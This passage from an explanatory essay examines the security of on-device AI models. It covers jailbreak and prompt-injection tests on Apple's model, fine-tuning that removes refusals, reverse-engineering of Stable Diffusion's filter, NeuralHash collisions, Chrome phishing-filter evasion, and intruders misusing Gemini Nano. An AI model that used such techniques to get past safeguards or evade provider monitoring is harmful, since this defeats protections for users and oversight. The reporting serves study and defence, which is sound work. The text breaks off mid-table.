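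Outsiders find it much harder to discover a policy that a company applies through training. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) summarises a Politico report on the guidelines Apple used to train its models. Politico had seen documents from a subcontractor in Barcelona, including guidelines for 2024 and a revised set from shortly after Trump returned to office. Someone with only the finished weights would have had to infer such guidelines by asking the model many questions.

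### Chrome's scam prompt and Stable Diffusion's hidden list

Google also left some of its instructions readable. In January 2025, Petrovic opened a configuration file from a test version of Chrome and found the prompt for scam detection (*What does Gemini think about your brand?*, 2025). Gemini Nano receives the text of a web page and has to name the brand the page represents and state the page's purpose in one sentence. A separate classifier then uses the two answers to decide whether the page is trustworthy. A fraudster who reads the prompt learns what information the classifier receives, but not how it decides.

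A filter's rules have long been difficult to hide once the filter is on other people's computers. Stable Diffusion was released with a filter that blacked out certain pictures. The code was public, but the developers had disguised the list of forbidden subjects. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what was on the list.

The filter used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar vectors. The developers stored only the vectors of 17 forbidden concepts, not the words. For each new picture *a* and forbidden concept *b*, the filter computed the cosine similarity:

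cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. If a picture had the vector (3, 4) and a concept had (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For an unrelated concept with the vector (4, −3), it would be 0. The filter blocked a picture if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold. The filter became stricter when a picture resembled any of three further concepts, all describing children.

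CLIP always gives the same phrase the same vector, so Rando and colleagues could run a long list of likely words through it and look for matches with the filter's vectors. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter did not block violent or gory pictures. It also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or "a man".

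The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because companies building apps on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence. Secrecy also did little to stop device holders, who could ignore the list and delete the filter from the code.

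### Getting past Apple's filters without removing them

People who leave Apple's filters in place can still try to get past them with jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to make a model give answers it should refuse. *A First Look*, by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, tested 2,280 of these prompts on Apple's on-device model, using a MacBook with a June 2025 test version of macOS 26. Another AI model graded the responses. Apple's model scored 99.5%, where 100% means no attack had any success. Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 92.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano scored 95.7%.

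The filters blocked most of the attacks before the model responded. CyCraft gave full marks for every block, so a filter that rejected every request would have scored 100%. The complaints about France and camping suggest that Apple achieved some of its safety in 2025 by rejecting too much.

Apple's model did less well against prompt injection, in which somebody adds instructions meant to override the app developer's own. It resisted 70.4% of 196 attempts, about the same as GPT-4.1 nano. Putting the important words of the developer's rules in capital letters, as Apple recommends, raised this to 76.0%.

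CyCraft also used a language model to attack Apple's model by rewording a harmful request after each response. In 13 of 50 runs, Apple's model gave technical detail that CyCraft judged potentially useful for wrongdoing. The final requests often resembled academic research, and CyCraft did not consider the answers overtly harmful. Even so, the result shows that testing with a fixed set of 2,280 prompts overstated the model's safety, because real attackers can also reword requests that fail.

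RSAC studied an attacker who does not own the device. In its scenario, an app asks Apple's model to process a web page or email that the attacker has partly written. The attack combined a string that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions with a way of disguising offensive wording from the filters. It succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, each with a randomly chosen task, an ordinary Wikipedia passage and a harmful sentence for the model to produce.

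RSAC's attack succeeded much more often than the attempts in CyCraft's injection test, about 30% of which worked. CyCraft reused examples from published research, while RSAC designed its attack to defeat this model and its filters together. The harm an attack could do depends on what the app lets the model see and control. Making a model insult its user is unpleasant, but the risk is more serious if the app gives the model access to health records.

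RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in its March 2026 updates. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports RSAC's estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million people had installed apps that might be vulnerable. The researchers had seen no sign that anyone had used the attack maliciously.

### Retraining a model to stop refusing

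Someone who has the weights can remove trained refusals directly, for example by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning used to require adjusting every weight, but a common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains only a small adapter. A table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million weights. LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two narrow tables. If each is 8 entries wide, they contain 32,768 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in the original table. Training so few numbers makes it practical to retrain a small model on modest hardware.

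Removing refusals takes very little data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews research that weakened a model's refusals with a handful of examples, and describes one method that needed only a single prompt. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 2B, which is about the size of Microsoft's Aion Instruct, refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples.

In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying about 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. To make sure the altered models were still capable, they counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

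Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no safer. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. The limit on lost ability mattered because careless retraining can ruin a model. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of the test questions correctly, down from 59%, so it might comply with any request but be of little use.

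Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though much less so than a deliberate attack did. A company that tunes an open-weight model on its customer service records could therefore ship a less safe model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that copies the pattern behind refusals from the original model's weights into those of the tuned one. RefusalGuard instead protects that pattern during fine-tuning. Whoever holds the weights must choose to use these methods, so they can help a careful company but cannot stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

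All these experiments used open-weight models, so their results apply most directly to Aion Instruct, which is also open-weight. Retraining Apple's model would first require extracting it and converting it into a trainable form, which gave the volunteers working on Gemini Nano a lot of trouble.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive further fine-tuning. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training. At each step, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful it becomes, and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. Another method, SEAM, is meant to ensure that any training towards harmful answers also ruins the model's general ability.

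Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences on three models and found none that withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. A version of Llama 3 8B published by TAR's developers did somewhat better, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Some of the lost marks were for answers in the wrong format, but most were for wrong answers.

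The defences worked better against weak attacks. When fine-tuning was limited to 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might prevent accidental damage or discourage a half-hearted attempt. But anyone with the weights can train for longer, and Booster failed against the full-strength attack.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the defenses TAR and SEAM on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using simple attacks that involve no further training. Without the attacks, the protected models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most tests. With them, the models answered between 16% and 96%. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. The paper's proposed improvement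 to the training reduced the attacks' success by only 10 to 20%.

Kuo and colleagues trace the problem to knowledge the model picked up in its original training. The defences make the model less likely to share this knowledge but leave it in the weights. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous material out of the model, an approach that Hossain and colleagues did not test. *Fool's Gold* raises another possibility, which is to deceive the people who strip out the refusals. Research it cites indicates that a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, so a defence might still influence the model's answers after an attacker has removed the refusals.

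### Filters that the owner has no reason to remove

How easily a filter can be removed matters most when it is meant to restrain the device's owner. Many local filters have other purposes. Stable Diffusion's developers wanted to spare people explicit pictures, and Apple seems to have wanted to spare them insensitive summaries of a bereavement. An owner who shares these goals will leave the filter on, so an easily removed filter works as well for them as one in a sealed enclave.

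The same is true of filters that protect the owner from somebody else. Someone who writes a hostile web page cannot delete a filter on a visitor's laptop. In RSAC's scenario, the attacker still had to get past both of Apple's filters, and Apple could respond by improving them. Attackers can test their attacks against the filters on their own devices, which weakens this protection somewhat but does not remove it.

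A filter against weapon instructions or malware may run on a computer owned by the person it is meant to stop. In that case, it stops only people who lack the skill or patience to alter the software, though they are probably the great majority.

Apple's filters sometimes restrict people who have no harmful purpose. The developer whose microphone recordings Apple's sanitizer blocked argued that users should be free to process their own files, whatever the names. Another developer's app, which summarises personal journals, hit an error because an entry described a violent crime against a friend. Because these users gain nothing from the filter, they may switch to a local model without one. Apple's permissive setting partly addresses the problem by letting an app summarise such an entry with the filter off, although the model itself may still refuse.

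## Unlimited testing against a local copy

To get a phishing page past other people's browsers, or a banned picture past a scanner, an attacker has to find an input that the filter misjudges, which usually takes many failed attempts. Each failed attempt on a hosted service carries a risk, but someone with a copy of the model can test inputs in private as often as they like.

### What query limits cost an attacker

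Suppose each attack query to a hosted service carries a 1% chance of a ban. An account then lasts 100 queries on average, so an attack that needs 10,000 queries uses up about 100 accounts. The chance of a single account lasting all 10,000 queries is 0.99^10,000, or less than one in 10^43. The attacker has to keep finding phone numbers or payment details that the provider hasn't seen before, and the provider may notice 100 accounts sending similar requests.

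The same attack on a local copy uses no accounts. If the model takes three seconds to answer, one laptop can make 10,000 attempts in a little over eight hours, and the provider has no record of them.

Real services treat some queries as more suspicious than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) distinguishes flagged queries, which the filter recognises as bad, from unflagged ones. A flagged query is much worse for the attacker because it can get an account suspended or an internet address blocked. If an attack sends *U* unflagged queries with a penalty of *a* each and *F* flagged queries with a penalty of *b* each, the total penalty is *aU* + *bF*. The paper introduces "stealthy" attacks that keep *F* low. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), these attacks cut the number of flagged queries to a few hundred, which is still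 plenty to alert a defender.

Avoiding flagged queries can also be expensive. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives an example in which 100 flagged queries use up 10 of an attacker's accounts, while the million unflagged queries sent alongside them use up about 400. With a local copy, both kinds of query cost roughly the price of the electricity.

Query limits also help protect the data a model learned from, since researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive training examples from finished models. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Susan Landau, Ronald Rivest and other security researchers, calls query control "the only real known defense at present". Query control means running the model on a trusted server, monitoring the queries, and cutting off anyone who seems to be trying to extract the model.

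### Gradients

Someone with the weights can also make much better guesses. Training programs use backpropagation to adjust the weights, but an attacker can use it to calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each part of the input would affect the model's output. For a picture, the gradient shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the output, and how strongly. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that helps, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

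A device holder with the model's weights can calculate a gradient with about as much work as running the model a few times. Someone without the weights has to estimate it by querying the model. The simplest way is to change one input number at a time and query again, which takes 388,800 queries for a single step on a 360 by 360 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel. This method also requires the service to return a precise score, not just a yes or no. Cleverer black-box methods need far fewer queries, but they still only estimate the gradient.

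Gradients are less useful for text than for images, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can use gradients to find promising token swaps, but then has to test them. Being able to make thousands of attempts therefore matters a great deal in attacks on language models.

### NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to look for known images of child abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Each phone would do the first part of the work with NeuralHash, which converts a picture into a string of 96 bits called a hash. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, so a picture should keep the same hash when resized or compressed. The phone could therefore compare a photo with a list of banned images without storing those images.

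Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

1. The software shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A small neural network with 1.8 million parameters reduces it to 128 numbers that describe its visual features.
3. The software multiplies these by a fixed table to get 96 new numbers.
4. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0.

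A collision occurs when two visibly different pictures have the same hash. Some collisions are inevitable because there are far more possible pictures than hashes, but people worried that attackers could also create them deliberately. An attacker could alter a harmless picture until its hash matched that of a banned image, then send it to someone in the hope that Apple's system would report the recipient.

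Apple had already included the model in iOS 14.3, according to *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), and outsiders reconstructed it in barely two weeks. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a press report that a GitHub user published the details on August 18 and that someone else claimed a collision within hours. Within two days, anonymous people had made several collisions with chosen images and released a toolkit for making more. Apple responded that the extracted version was not the final one.

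Struppek's team then measured how easy such attacks were. They took the network from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for Apple's banned list. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they chose the most similar hash on the list and altered the picture by following the gradient to try to match all 96 bits. This worked for 90.81% of the pictures and took an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, though these were often hard to notice.

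Hiding a picture from the scanner was even easier, since changing a single bit is enough to prevent an exact match. The researchers managed this for every picture, in about five steps on average. When they tried to alter as few pixels as possible, they succeeded with 98% of the pictures, changing an average of 21.5 out of 129,600 pixels.

However, hiding a picture did not require a copy of the model. Struppek and colleagues found that flipping a picture left to right, which any image editor can do, changed 29% of its hash bits on average. Keeping NeuralHash on a server would not have prevented this. The local copy let attackers make changes people could barely see, and made it practical to create collisions.

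Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found collisions without gradients or any knowledge of how NeuralHash works. They hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities and looked for different pictures with the same hash. If the 96 bits were random and independent, the first match would take about 2^48 pictures, or 281 trillion. It took about 70,000, because photos of faces tend to produce similar bits. The researchers needed only many attempts, which a server with a quota could have refused. Apple reproduced their results. It has withdrawn its plan to scan photos, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose it has not disclosed.

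### Apple's second hash

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) described further protections against the collisions. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each uploaded photo but could not determine whether the photo matched the list. Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account reached a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The servers would then check small copies of those photos with a second, independent hash, and people would review any that matched again. Apple kept the second hash secret, so nobody outside the company could test pictures against it.

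To frame someone, an attacker would therefore need to get about 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library, and each picture would have to fool both hashes. The attacker would also need to know which hashes were on the banned list. Apple encrypted that list, but the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that anyone who has a banned image can calculate its hash.

Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, tested whether CLIP, the model used in Stable Diffusion's safety filter, could serve as a second check. CLIP distinguished the two pictures in a published hash collision, but the test was small and CLIP is not Apple's secret hash. *Bugs in our Pockets* casts doubt on a second check by citing research in which changes that fooled one perceptual hash often fooled others. Still, an attacker would have to fool Apple's second hash without seeing its output, so Apple's defence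 against forged matches seems fairly strong.

The second hash on Apple's servers cannot catch a banned picture that someone has altered to avoid a match on the phone, because the servers can open only the vouchers of photos that matched there. A secret check on a server can correct a local filter's false alarms, but it can catch what the filter missed only if the server can also examine everything the filter let through, which Apple designed its system to avoid.

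### The warning about scanning on users' devices

*Bugs in our Pockets* opposes client-side scanning, in which software searches users' own devices for forbidden material. Because this software works against the device's owner, the owner may have a reason to defeat it. Attackers who have a copy of the scanner can take it apart and test it repeatedly until they can hide forbidden material or make harmless files set off alarms. Enough false alarms could overwhelm the people who review them.

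The provider also loses some advantages. A spam filter on a server can compare messages across millions of accounts and learn from users' spam reports. A scanner on a phone has less computing power and can check only what is on that phone.

The group's other main worry was who controls the scanner. A government could order a company to add political material to its list, and owners would struggle to find out because the list has to stay secret. In 2009 China required every computer sold there to include a program called Green Dam. The authorities promoted it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. A bug in the program let any website a user visited take over the computer.

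### Chrome's phishing filter

The people who want to defeat a browser's phishing filter are unknown to the browser's maker and have their own copies of the filter. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined the filter that Chrome, which had more than a billion users, then used to recognise new phishing pages.

The filter looked for features such as particular words in the page or a web address made only of numbers. It had 2,130 rules, nearly all of which combined between one and four features. If *W*ᵢ is the weight of rule *i* and *V*ᵢ is the product of its feature values, each between 0 and 1, the filter computed

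*L* = Σ *W*ᵢ*V*ᵢ

and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = *e*^*L* / (1 + *e*^*L*)

If a page scored at least 0.5, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's servers, which made the final decision. If it scored less, Chrome opened the page without contacting them.

Google tried to hide the features by storing only their cryptographic hashes, which nobody can reverse directly. But the researchers could hash a guess and check whether the result was on the list. They tried old phishing addresses, large collections of text in seven languages, and short combinations of letters. After about a dozen hours of computing, they had recovered 815 of the 1,009 features and could fully read 84.8% of the rules. They also read the weights from the browser's memory.

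They then collected 100 real phishing pages and disguised them, either by adding features that the filter associated with legitimate pages or by removing suspicious ones. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter. For example, adding six phrases to a fake Chase Bank login page reduced its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, so each phrase lowered *L* by about 1.25 on average. Liang and colleagues showed that the phrases added to get past Chrome's filter could be hidden from visitors by making them the same colour as the background. Google's developers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page from their server-side filter while keeping it both useful and convincing.

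The server check did not help because Chrome contacted Google only about pages that the local filter already suspected. Apple's second hash would likewise have missed any image that got past the first.

Google later went beyond readable rules and added a neural network that judges what a page looks like. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that they could completely bypass this filter too, with pages that still looked convincing to people. They also proposed two defences.

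### Apps built on public models

An attacker can sometimes practise on a public model that resembles the target. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) extracted 267 models from Android apps and found that 182 were identical copies from a Google toolkit. About half of the other 85 were at least 80% similar in structure to a public model in Google's online library. Many developers had evidently taken a public model and retrained part of it for their own purpose.

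Mobile AI software disables backpropagation, but the public version of a model allows it. An attacker can therefore calculate gradients on the public version, use them to alter a picture, and feed the result to the app's model.

The researchers tried this on ten apps, using ten pictures and 11 attack methods for each. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and people could not see that anyone had altered the picture. Attacks built on the matching public model succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 7% for attacks built on a randomly chosen one. These are five of the ten apps:

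| What the app's model does | Similarity to its public model | Success using the matching public model | Success using a random public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancers | 98% | 57% | 31% |
| Identifies Pokémon | 97% | 45% | 20% |
| Identifies scenes | 81% | 28% | 2% |
| Judges traffic conditions | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| Detects spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |

The correlation between similarity and success across the ten apps was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. That is a strong correlation, but the experiment was small, with ten apps and ten pictures for each.

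In a follow-up, *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built substitute models closer to their targets. The later survey by Huang and colleagues reports that this attack worked on 38 of 53 apps. It also describes researchers who attacked models in iPhone apps by practising on the apps' Android versions.

These results weaken the case for encrypting a model that a developer has adapted from a public one. Encryption can stop people from copying the adapted weights, but not from practising attacks on the original. A company that adapts an open-weight model and offers it only as a hosted service has the same problem.

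### From one copy to all the others

An attack that works on one copy of a model should normally work on every other copy of the same version, because they do the same calculation with the same numbers. Liang's team made this point about Chrome, where a single disguised page could get past the filter on every visitor's computer. Results vary more with language models, because they often choose among likely tokens at random and the app may add instructions or text that the attacker can't see. A string that works every time on the attacker's laptop might therefore work only some of the time on a victim's.

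A provider could give users different versions of a filter, so that an attack developed on one copy is less likely to work on others. *Bugs in our Pockets* recommends this where possible, so that a single failure doesn't affect everybody. Apple, however, had promised to send the same photo-scanning software and the same list to every user in the world, so that no government could secretly have one person's phone searched for something else. Uniform software is easier for outsiders to check but also easier to attack at scale. Apple's choice seems right for a scanner that reports people to the authorities. A scam filter doesn't report anyone, so its maker has less reason to keep every copy the same.

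### From a local model to a hosted one

Local copies could also help people attack a provider's more capable hosted models. Apple says all its 2026 models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them for different designs and uses. Its phone and server models might therefore have inherited some of the same weaknesses. Apple's description includes no test of whether an attack on one works on another.

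RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model may or may not work on the server models. The Android results are a poor guide because the app models that were easiest to attack had kept nearly all of a public model's weights and structure, while Apple's models differ in size and architecture and went through further training.

Even a low rate of transfer could be useful to an attacker. Suppose the attacker makes 10,000 attempts on a local model, picks the 20 most successful inputs and sends only those to the hosted service. With the same 1% chance of a ban per query, the account has an 82% chance of surviving all 20. If each input has a 10% chance of working on the hosted model, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The 88% figure is somewhat optimistic for the attacker, because inputs developed on the same model may all fail for the same reason. But the attack now needs about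 one account instead of 100, and 20 requests are far below the daily limit on Apple's servers.

A provider can reduce this risk by using different safety filters on its servers than the ones it ships to devices. Attackers could still practise on the local model, but they would have to test their inputs against the server's filters within its query limits.

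## Model use that no provider can see

Query limits slow down people who abuse a hosted service, but to stop them the provider has to notice the abuse and close their accounts. A model on a laptop runs without contacting the provider, so the provider has no traffic to inspect and no account to close.

### How a provider catches abusers

Software searches a hosted service's logs for signs of abuse, such as text that resembles a known scam. Once the software flags an account, investigators can read its earlier conversations and look for other accounts with the same payment details, IP address or phrasing. The provider can then ban the linked accounts, warn other companies and give the police what it has found.

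OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, that were using the chatbot in covert political campaigns. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the group also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

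According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, so OpenAI could read the operators' own account of the campaign and investigate how much of it had worked. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators producing campaign material with its models. It also reports that OpenAI shared information on the Russian and Iranian groups with the relevant authorities.

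Providers can also use logs to connect activities that look unrelated from outside. In early 2025 OpenAI attributed both short comments on X and articles on Latin American news sites to one Chinese operation. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the company could not have made that connection "without our view of their use of AI" (Axios, *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, 2025).

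A small local model can write internal reports and polish articles, though less well. If the Russian and Iranian groups had used one, OpenAI could not have read their conversations or banned their accounts. The groups also would not have needed VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Both used them, and the Russian group had to because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

Monitoring a hosted service has limits too. The articles OpenAI found under the fake Iranian bylines date from July 2025 to October 2026, so that campaign had been running for more than a year when the company announced the ban. OpenAI has also found that banned scammers very often try to start again with altered methods, which is one reason it exchanges information with Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that a group may use different companies' models at different stages of its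 work, so each provider sees only part of the activity. A careful group could do the most incriminating part on a local model and the rest on a hosted one.

### What Google can see of Gemini Nano

*Beware of the tiny agents in your browser*, a study of Chrome's Prompt API by the security company Mint Security, quotes Google's promise that using the model sends no data to Google or anyone else. Mint Security points out that no provider therefore holds a log a company could check after something goes wrong.

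*Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the April notice that Chrome would open the Prompt API to all websites, lists counters that Google keeps for each function a page can call. Google could tell from such counters that websites were using the model more often, but not what anyone had asked it.

An employer also cannot detect the use of an on-device model by monitoring network connections. A company can usually see or block its computers' connections to a hosted AI service because the service has known internet addresses. Once Chrome has downloaded Gemini Nano, however, using the model requires no connection.

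Google can still publish rules. In one version of its guide to the Prompt API, it told web developers to acknowledge its Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy before using the model. Google could visit a public website and inspect its code for violations, but it has no similar way to check on someone using the model alone at home.

That person is one of three parties who can use the same copy of Gemini Nano without a provider seeing it. The others are a website the person visits and an intruder who has broken into the computer. If the device holder wants help writing scam emails, the only obstacles are the model's trained refusals and its limited ability, because there is no account to ban. Websites and intruders use somebody else's computer, so the owner has a reason to want to know about that use.

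### An intruder on the computer

In *Living off the Local Model* (2026), Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Lucas of NVIDIA tested what an intruder could do with Gemini Nano. The title refers to "living off the land", in which intruders use software already on a computer because security tools are less likely to react to a trusted program than to a new one.

They assumed that the intruder already had an ordinary user's access, for example after a phishing email, and wanted to find the valuable files. Malware that uses a language model has generally had to call a hosted one, because models are too large to bring along unnoticed. The provider can then cancel the malware's credentials, and the company under attack can spot its traffic. Neither defense works when the malware uses Chrome's model, because that model runs on the victim's own computer.

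The first test was to find files containing credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Fleshman and Lucas gave the model 500 program files, half of which held real credentials. The other half held decoys, such as placeholder passwords. The model's recall, the share of real cases it found, was 0.93. Its precision, the share of flagged files that really held credentials, was only 0.65. The F1 score combines the two:

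F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.65 × 0.93 / (0.65 + 0.93) = 0.77

The model flagged about 232 of the 250 files with credentials, but also about 125 of the 250 decoys. When the researchers replaced the decoys with ordinary program files, precision rose to 0.90 and F1 to 0.91.

An intruder would see more false alarms than the higher score suggests, because few files on a real computer contain credentials. If the second test was also evenly split, a precision of 0.90 means that the model wrongly flagged about one ordinary file in ten. On a computer with 10,000 files, 100 of them with credentials, it would find 93 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The intruder would still have only about 1,100 files to search instead of 10,000. Running the model on all 10,000 would take just under four hours at 1.4 seconds per prompt, the speed on the test laptop's graphics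 chip.

Fleshman and Lucas also tested other skills an intruder might want:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find files with credentials among decoys | F1 0.77 |
| Find files with credentials among ordinary program files | F1 0.91 |
| Sort the credentials by type | F1 0.68 |
| Find emails with any personal data | F1 0.92 |
| Find emails with contact details, financial data or government identifiers | F1 0.74 |
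| Recognise the subject of a photo, from ten categories | 98% correct |
| Call the right software tool, or none if none fits | 86% correct |

The emails came from a public research collection of staff mailboxes at Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Another AI model labelled the personal data in them, so those scores measure how closely Gemini Nano agreed with that model, which may have made mistakes.

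The last row matters most for anyone who wants the model to act as well as read. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something, such as open a file. Gemini Nano chose the right tool from several and filled in the details correctly 92% of the time. When no tool suited the request, it made no call 75% of the time and invented a plausible one the rest of the time.

Finally, the researchers staged a complete operation. The model had to read a password from a picture of a sticky note, use it to open an encrypted archive, work out which of five files inside held a secret key, and copy that file to a folder for removal. With a numbered plan and a checklist of finished steps, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%). In two of the nine failures, it copied a to-do list instead of the file with the key. In the other seven, it misread the password so often that it ran out of steps.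 With only a general instruction to recover any credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials.

The operation takes about nine tool calls if the model reads every file. If each call independently had a 92% chance of being right, the model would get all nine right only 47% of the time. With the plan, it did much better than that, partly because it could retry after a wrong password. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans badly but reliably carries out a plan someone else wrote.

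The tests show less clearly how much an intruder gains from using the model. Fleshman and Lucas did not compare it with conventional programs that search for credentials by pattern, without AI. They also wrote the successful plan themselves, and an intruder who can do that could probably do the job by hand on a single computer. The model would save more time on a large collection of documents, or on many computers at once. Google is likely to keep improving Gemini Nano's reading and summarising, and any intruder would get those improvements free.

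### Why Google left the access checks alone

A person must click or type on a web page before the page can make Chrome download the model. Fleshman and Lucas found that software already on the computer could satisfy or avoid this check, and reported it to Google on November 10, 2026. Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

The decision follows from a general rule about what Chrome tries to defend against. Its security FAQ says that software running with a user's access "can do anything you can do", and Google's reward programme for reported flaws excludes those that depend on such access. The click is meant to restrain websites, and Google does not treat it as a security boundary against programs on the computer.

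This position is reasonable because an intruder with that much access can already open the victim's files and could tamper with any check inside the browser. A stricter check on Gemini Nano would also not stop an intruder from bringing an open-weight model, although copying several gigabytes onto the victim's computer is slow and might attract attention. But Google's decision leaves the computer's owner, or the owner's employer, to deal with the problem.

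### Websites that run the model

A website has much less power than an intruder. The model receives only what the page sends it, and the Prompt API does not let the page search the visitor's files. But any site can try to use the model without breaking into anything.

The claims about consent and visibility in TrendAI's November 2026 warning are fairly consistent with Chrome's documentation. Google describes no prompt asking visitors to let a site use the model, and no sign that it is running. The closest thing to consent is the click before the download, which can be on anything, so a visitor who presses a button to read an article may not know that it also started a download of several gigabytes.

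The documentation is less clear about what happens once the model is on the computer. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, a page can start a session with the model only if the visitor has recently interacted with the page. Fleshman and Lucas found that Chrome started sessions without a click if it already had the model. Even if Chrome always required a click, visitors would not be told that clicking let the page use the model.

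TrendAI's summary omits that, by default, only the page a person is visiting and frames from the same site can use the model. An advertisement from another company therefore needs the page's permission. The developer Voss calls this the only permission boundary in the design and objects that it separates frames from each other, whereas people might expect it to separate the site from its visitors. Voss agrees with TrendAI that there is no limit on a site's requests.

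In a November 2025 review for the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, Cáceres compared the risk of sites misusing this access to cryptomining, in which a site uses visitors' processors to earn digital currency for its owner. A site could likewise use visitors' computers to generate text for its own business, at their expense. Cáceres also noted that the defences are likely to be the same as for older web technologies, which already let pages run heavy calculations. A site could also send visitors its own model, so Gemini Nano mainly saves it the cost and delay of doing so.

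The model also creates a tracking risk, because a page can check whether it is available in Chrome, which reveals something about the visitor's hardware. Voss points out that sites can combine such details to recognise a device without the visitor's permission.

Google's promise that prompts stay on the device is also limited, because it covers the model and not the web page that calls it. The page receives the answer and can send it to its own server. Mint Security built test browser extensions around Gemini Nano and showed that text planted on a web page could make the extensions send a user's private information to an outsider, even though Google received none of it.

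Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the Prompt API before Chrome released it, and MDN now lists two browser makers as opponents. In the discussion of Bogadi's notice, Rick Byers, one of the engineers reviewing the release, argued that many of the standards reviewers' concerns were inherent risks, and that Chrome should accept them and learn from experience after release.

### What can replace the provider's monitoring

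Several measures can do part of the provider's job, but each works against different people:

| Measure | Device holder | Website | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
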